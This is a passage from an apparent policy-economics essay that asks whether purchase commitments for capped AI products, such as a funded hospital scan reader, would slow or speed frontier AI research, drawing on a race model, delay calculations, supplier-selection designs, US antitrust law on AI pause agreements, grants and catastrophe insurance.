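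Gan's model does not include purchase commitments. Customers in the model use compute, but their payments don't affect what a laboratory tries to maximise, so what follows about commitments is inference from the model and not one of Gan's results. Gan argues that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, will not slow the race because it leaves each company free to choose its research share. The most direct inference is that a contract limiting only the product leaves them just as free to choose that share.

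A commitment could also change the number of competitors. In the model, two laboratories spend 11% of their compute on research and finish in about 28 months. Three spend 50%, and four spend 95%, the most the model allows, and finish in less than 15 months. A contract that turned a struggling start-up into a fourth contender could therefore do more harm than a much larger payment to an established leader. But if each additional laboratory brings its own danger, the share of compute spent on research can fall as laboratories join, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

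### How much delay would a contract buy?

Gan's paper also has a formula for how long a laboratory takes to finish. With the paper's assumptions that compute doubles every six months and that four times as much research compute makes research twice as fast, it becomes

T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50 / x))

where T is in months and x is the percentage of compute that goes to research. At x = 50 the square root is 1 and T is 18.

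Suppose a contract for capped AI cuts research's share of compute by five percentage points, so that x falls to 45. Then √(50/45) is 1.054, and multiplying by 1.83 gives 1.93. Adding 1 gives 2.93, whose base-2 logarithm is 1.55, so T is 18.6 months. Losing a tenth of its research compute therefore delays the laboratory by about 18 days. The delay is short because research speed depends only weakly on compute and because a slower laboratory has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages. Even halving the research share, to 25%, delays the finish by only about four months.

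The contract also brings in money, some of which may buy more compute. Gan takes the growth of compute as given, so varying the total is an extension of the formula and not a result from the paper. If total compute is larger by a fraction k throughout, x(1 + k) replaces x:

| Research share | Change in total compute | Months to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 18.0 |
| 45% | none | 18.6 |
| 45% | 5% more | 18.3 |
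| 45% | 11% more | 18.0 |
| 45% | 20% more | 17.6 |

With 11% more compute, 45% of the new total equals 50% of the old one, so the delay disappears. With 20% more, the laboratory finishes about 13 days earlier than it would without the contract.

Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of the money involved. Five per cent of its first-half compute spending is about $450 million. A contract that used that much compute would bring in about $3 billion every six months if it earned Anthropic's average revenue per dollar of compute used to serve customers. That would be more than enough to buy 11% more compute, which would cost about $1 billion, or 20% more, which would cost $1.8 billion. But the laboratory would have to find the chips, and it might spend the money on something else.

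A contract of fixed size also uses a smaller share of the laboratory's compute as the laboratory grows. If total compute doubles every six months, a job that uses 5% of it at the start uses 2.5% after six months and less than 1% by the end. The same equations then give a delay of about six days instead of 18. To keep using 5%, the buyer would have to double the contract every six months.

Reusing capped work in frontier research reduces the delay further. If 40% of the capped work were equally useful at the frontier, the laboratory would lose the equivalent of three percentage points of research instead of five, and T would be 18.3 months even with no extra compute.

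### A good income for the losers

The best theoretical case for a commitment comes from the same model, in which laboratories race because the winner gets much more than the others. If a company could make a good profit from capped AI whether or not it won, it would lose less by coming second and have less reason to hurry.

Judging by Gan's figures, the size of the prize could matter a great deal. Cutting it from a half to a quarter of the industry's final value, with nothing else changed, lowers the research share from 50% to 8% and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. The arrival time given by the formula rises from 18 months to about 29.

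But such a change would be extremely expensive. In the model, each laboratory that survives keeps a value B, and the winner also gets a prize worth 3B. With three laboratories, the industry is worth 6B, and the prize is half of that. To reduce the prize to a quarter of the industry's value by paying laboratories, a buyer would have to raise each B to 3B. That would add 6B, as much as the whole industry was worth before the payments. EconoTimes reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its last private funding round. If three companies were each worth that much, the buyer would have to add about $2.9 trillion.

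A smaller commitment would still have a noticeable effect. Adding 1% to the industry's value, about $29 billion at the same valuations, lowers π from 0.5 to 0.495. Interpolating between Gan's results gives a drop in the research share to roughly 48%, which delays the finish by about six days. This estimate is too rough for setting a budget, but it shows that the idea isn't hopeless for a group of governments.

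Whether a commitment slows or speeds frontier research depends on who can expect the money. If the best frontier model makes the best capped product, the winner of the race would also win the contract, so the $29 billion adds to the prize. Then π rises to 0.505 and the laboratories race slightly faster. Distillation makes it fairly likely that the same laboratory would win both when the product is a small general model. This is less likely for a medical system that depends mostly on hospital data and regulatory approval.

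According to Gan's summary, Armstrong and colleagues (2016) showed how the value of finishing first in an AI race can weaken a developer's reasons to be careful. On that view, a commitment helps if it narrows the gap in reward between first and second place, and does harm if it widens that gap.

Jensen and colleagues (2023) examined compute prices and safety subsidies in a race where developers divide the compute they buy between safety and performance. Their setting is closer to the finance channel. A contract that lets a laboratory buy compute more cheaply helps it do whatever it chooses next, and the buyer of a capped product has no say in that choice.

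Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that choose how fast to advance when both face the same danger of disaster. The firms race indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Secrecy about capabilities makes it harder to keep to a slower pace. If this is right, a commitment would have little effect on laboratories that consider the danger small. It might have more effect on those that already want to slow down but are afraid of losing customers.

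### When each effect would be larger

The scheme would tend to slow frontier research first and help pay for it later, because a shortage of chips is likely to ease as the contract's income helps to buy more of them. An early evaluation would therefore make the scheme look better than it is.

| Circumstances | More likely effect on frontier research |
|---|---|
| The supplier has plenty of cash but can't get more chips | Slower, if the chips come from research and not from other customers |
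| The supplier is short of cash and chips are for sale | Faster, because the contract pays for expansion |
| The work produces methods or data that general models can use | Faster, even if a separate team does it |
| The winner of the race would also win the contract | Faster, because the prize is larger |
| Laboratories that lose the race can still earn a good return | Slower, if the return is large compared with the prize |
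| A specialist with no frontier research supplies the product | Little direct effect, apart from chips and rent |

A $1.5 billion contract would probably not change the pace of Anthropic's research much at the company's present size. The payment is too small to change what Anthropic can afford, and the work would use too few chips to delay its research. A contract worth several billion dollars a year could affect the pace, but on average terms it would bring in far more money than its compute would cost. That surplus would favour more frontier research unless chips stayed scarce for years.

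The compute channel works best when the buyer pays little more than the cost of running the system, because the laboratory then has little left to spend on expansion. But a laboratory short of chips would reject such a contract while other customers were paying nearly seven times the cost of the compute. The buyer would have to offer a comparable margin, which could later pay for more frontier research.

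## Which terms would make a commitment less likely to fund the frontier?

A hypothetical $2 billion fund pays for software that reads hospital scans. The software accepts X-rays and CT images, returns findings from an agreed list and does nothing else, but there is no limit on how accurate it may be. Hospitals in poorer countries decide whether to use it. For each scan, the fund pays the supplier $4 and the hospital adds 50 cents, while reading the scan costs the supplier $1.50. The fund therefore covers 500 million scans and leaves suppliers a combined margin of $1.5 billion.

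A company that specialises in medical imaging would have to spend $200 million to develop the system, with a 40% chance of success. A frontier laboratory could adapt its own general model for $50 million, with an 80% chance of success. Successful suppliers split the scans equally. The results below depend heavily on the assumption that laboratories can supply the system more cheaply.

### Four ways to choose suppliers

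| Who may bid | Who would bid | What research would change | What the buyer must verify | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Mostly frontier laboratories | Some adaptation of general models | The product's scope | The money becomes profit for frontier developers |
| Everyone except frontier developers | Imaging specialists and device makers | More medical research, with little change at the frontier | Scope, ownership and the origin of the base model | A frontier developer supplies the model or buys the winner |
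| Firms that accept a firm-wide restriction | Specialists, and perhaps a struggling general developer | Less frontier research, but only at firms that give it up | Every large training run in the company | Only firms with nothing to give up sign |
| Everyone, alongside a tax or legal limit on frontier training | Specialists and laboratories | Less frontier research and more medical research | Scope, while the government checks training | The law never passes, or developers train abroad |

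Ignore the wait for payment for now. If M is the total margin and n similar companies bid, each with a chance p of success, each can expect

M × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / n

Seven specialists could each expect $208 million, just enough to cover their costs, while eight could each expect only $184 million. So seven would bid and spend a total of $1.4 billion on research, with a 97% chance that at least one would succeed.

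If three frontier laboratories can bid too, no specialist enters, because even a lone specialist would expect only $187 million. The laboratories spend $150 million on research and make a profit of about $1.3 billion, so this design is a poor choice for someone who wants to avoid funding the frontier. An ordinary health donor might still prefer it, because the chance of a working system rises to 99% and the laboratories would probably accept much less than $4 a scan.

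Excluding frontier developers prevents most of that, but it doesn't slow those developers down, because the specialists have few frontier researchers to reassign. The buyer has to define a frontier developer by the largest training run anywhere in the corporate group, or a laboratory could bid through a subsidiary. Payments should also stop if a frontier developer buys the supplier, although many founders hope to sell their companies and some won't bid under that term.

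A firm-wide restriction would attract the wrong companies. The fund's entire margin is less than 0.2% of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation, so no leading laboratory would give up frontier research for it. An imaging specialist would sign readily because it has no such research to give up. The most useful signatory would be a general developer that is about to fall behind, because in Gan's race model removing a contender can matter a lot. But a rival could hire that developer's researchers and take over its chips.

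Of these additions, only a tax or legal limit affects laboratories that never bid. Suppose a laboratory must build the scan reader from scratch, with the specialists' $200 million cost and 40% chance of success, using a team that could earn $500 million at the frontier. It needs a margin of ($200 million + $500 million) / 0.4 = $1.75 billion, which is more than the whole fund offers. If a tax halves what the team could earn at the frontier, the required margin falls to $1.125 billion. Climate economists use this argument for combining a subsidy with a tax.

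The buyer can't count on such a law. A sensible compromise is to exclude frontier developers at first and admit them once a binding limit on training is in force, because they could then no longer spend the profits on the training the buyer fears.

### What the other terms cost

Payment per use, the form of subsidy that Kremer and colleagues analyse for vaccines, makes a supplier's income depend on whether hospitals find the product good enough to use. A supplier earns nothing from a system that meets the specification but that no hospital uses. A lump sum of $2 billion for the first approved system would be simpler, but the winner could spend it immediately on anything, and would have less reason to maintain the product.

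However, waiting for payment is harder on small companies. If the $1.5 billion margin arrives in equal parts over eight years, it is worth about $1.08 billion to a company that can raise money at 8% and $841 million to one that has to pay 15%. At 15%, three specialists would bid instead of seven, and the chance of a working system would fall to 78%.

Paying in stages can bring some companies back. Suppose the buyer takes $500 million from the per-scan payments and offers $100 million to each of the first five companies whose prototype passes an early test. If every bidder can pass it, five companies enter and the chance of a working system rises to 92%. However, the fund then covers 125 million fewer scans and spends an average of $300 million on companies whose systems never reach a hospital.

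A public buyer may want to require suppliers to publish their methods so that others can build on them, but frontier developers can build on them too, as happened with the training method Muon. The contract could require suppliers to publish accuracy results, known failures and how they prepared medical data, while letting them keep general training methods private. This secrecy would make it harder for other companies to compete and for outside researchers to check the work, and it would end once staff took the methods to new jobs.

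A ban on building from a frontier model removes the laboratories' main advantage, but the product will probably be weaker, later or more expensive. The ban should exempt older open models, such as those released at least two years ago, because a free download gives the developer no direct revenue. Many small companies can't afford to train a base model, so without the exemption the buyer could lose many of the specialists it wants.

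The contract also needs a way to update its limit. A fixed schedule might allow 40 kinds of finding at first, 80 after three years and 120 after six, while always forbidding conversation, programming and unsupervised action. Suppliers could plan for this, and no laboratory could raise the limit by releasing a better model. But whoever writes the schedule has to guess what hospitals will need, and a supplier may hold back an improvement until the next increase. An expert panel could correct bad guesses, but it could also tighten the limit after a company had spent its $200 million. The contract should therefore let the panel only loosen the limit, and only within stated bounds.

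### Making the promise last

Suppliers must believe the money will still be there in the eighth year. A private fund can put all $2 billion in escrow. Governments find this harder because legislatures usually approve spending one year at a time, and US federal contracts normally let the government cancel for its own convenience. A government could pay the full amount to independent trustees at the start or promise a large cancellation fee. Either would make the promise more believable, but the money would be unavailable if something more urgent came up.

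Escrow secures the fund's promise, but it doesn't protect the supplier if hospitals come to want a different system. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that an uncapped system becomes so much better that hospitals switch to it for good. The supplier would then be paid for an average of only 3.3 of the eight years. At a 15% cost of capital, a successful supplier's expected margin would fall to about $405 million. A lone bidder with a 40% chance of success could expect $162 million, and no specialist would spend $200 million for that.

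The fund could promise to keep paying a quarter of the lost margin after hospitals switch. A lone bidder would then expect about $206 million, barely enough to justify entering. To make the promise believable, the buyer would have to accept that it might pay for years for a product nobody uses.

Making hospitals keep the capped system would be worse, because its extra mistakes would harm patients. A better commitment would cover a job where an uncapped system is unlikely to have a large advantage, and would limit what the system does without limiting its accuracy. Reading scans may be such a job. For a programming assistant, I would be surprised if the yearly risk were as low as 20%.

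### Would competition law get in the way?

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued the companies in California. They claim that an agreement among rivals to progress more slowly makes paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. They also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*).

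*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains the law behind such claims. US courts ordinarily treat an agreement among competitors to limit output as illegal whatever its purpose. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Safety may not count as a benefit. The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from an association of engineers, which had argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

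An open fund that limits only the product raises little concern. A single buyer who excludes frontier developers is probably safe too, because buyers acting alone can generally choose their suppliers. Joint buying is less clearly safe. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to buying groups, but the excluded laboratories could call the arrangement a boycott. It also matters who joins. Google and Anthropic both help pay for carbon removal through Frontier, and if they jointly funded contracts that kept other developers away from frontier AI, the arrangement would look much more like the one alleged in the lawsuit.

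Firm-wide restrictions carry the most legal risk. A contract between one buyer and one laboratory is not an agreement between competitors, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason. In a loosely similar case, ChatGPT users alleged that Microsoft had undermined OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. The judge dismissed their antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*, but that ruling is weak evidence of how a court would treat a contract meant to restrict research.

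The risk grows if several laboratories sign with the same fund. Felstead considers a proposal in which each laboratory contracts separately with the same auditor, who can trigger a pause. This is easier to defend than a direct agreement between laboratories, but it can have the same effect, because one company's failed test stops another company's work. A laboratory worried about the race will want its restriction to begin only when its rivals have also signed. That clause might persuade it to sign, but it would also be strong evidence of an agreement among competitors. Subscribers could then claim the same harm as in the September lawsuit, and laboratories would probably ask the fund to cover their legal costs.

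Congress could reduce the risk. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would exempt agreements to delay or limit AI development if their only purpose is to reduce certain security risks. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department first and prove they acted in good faith if sued. A contract to buy a scan reader and restrict the supplier's research might not qualify, because buying medical software is another purpose. Putting the restriction in a separate agreement might help, though a court could still consider the two together.

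Guidance from federal agencies would offer less protection. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), whose authors advised on the bill, points out that such guidance wouldn't stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, and their reviews of individual plans often take months.

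Support for an antitrust exemption is limited. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that harm competition. The Trump administration has called the companies' request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves companies more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

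This debate is about agreements among sellers. It is unsettled how courts would treat a buyer who pays several sellers to stay below a limit. A legal limit on training would avoid most of the problem because, as Felstead explains, companies that obey a statute are not conspiring.

### Grants and insurance

The same $2 billion could pay for ten grants of $200 million to developers of limited systems. If each team had a 40% chance of succeeding, four would succeed on average, and the chance of at least one success would be over 99%. Grants reach companies that can't wait years for payment, and the funder can choose teams with no ties to the frontier. But this plan leaves nothing to help hospitals pay for scans. The teams also keep the money if they build something useless, so their chance of success may be lower than 40%.

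A fairer comparison is five grants, with the other $1 billion subsidising 250 million scans. This option and the pull fund with staged payments both give a 92% chance of a working system, but the pull fund has enough money for 375 million scans. The pull fund is better if suppliers can trust that hospitals will keep using the product. If there were a 20% risk each year that hospitals switch to an uncapped system, only one company would bid for the staged fund, and the fund's chance of success would drop to 40%, while the grants would still give 92%.

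Insurance requirements would act on frontier developers directly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how a company may take too little care if it could never pay for the harm it might cause. Insurance can make this worse, because an insured company has less to lose. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer more than offsets this effect by monitoring the company, charging more for dangerous behaviour or refusing cover.

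Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, expects this to work best for catastrophes that hurt people who are not customers. It would add less for errors such as a misread scan, because customers and ordinary liability already give the supplier a reason to be careful. Trout recommends a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophic risks, preferably through a specialised insurer the developers own together. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer it owned alone.

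For example, suppose each laboratory must buy $50 billion of cover. If the insurer estimates a laboratory's yearly chance of a full claim at 0.5%, the basic premium is $250 million. At 0.1%, it is $50 million. The $200 million difference rewards caution at no cost to the public, but it is only about 0.3% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. An insurer's refusal to cover a laboratory would have a much larger effect if the law barred uninsured laboratories from training. Insurers may also underprice the risk to win business, and no policy can compensate for a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to pay.

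Pull funding is the better choice when the product is fairly close to finished, its users can judge its quality, and companies outside the frontier can afford to build it. The buyer should also want the product for its own sake, because a fund on these terms could deliver a good scan reader without slowing any frontier laboratory. If the basic research hasn't been done, grants should come first, followed by a purchase commitment once there is something specific to buy. A buyer who mainly wants less frontier research would probably do better to spend the money on getting a legal limit or a strict insurance requirement adopted.
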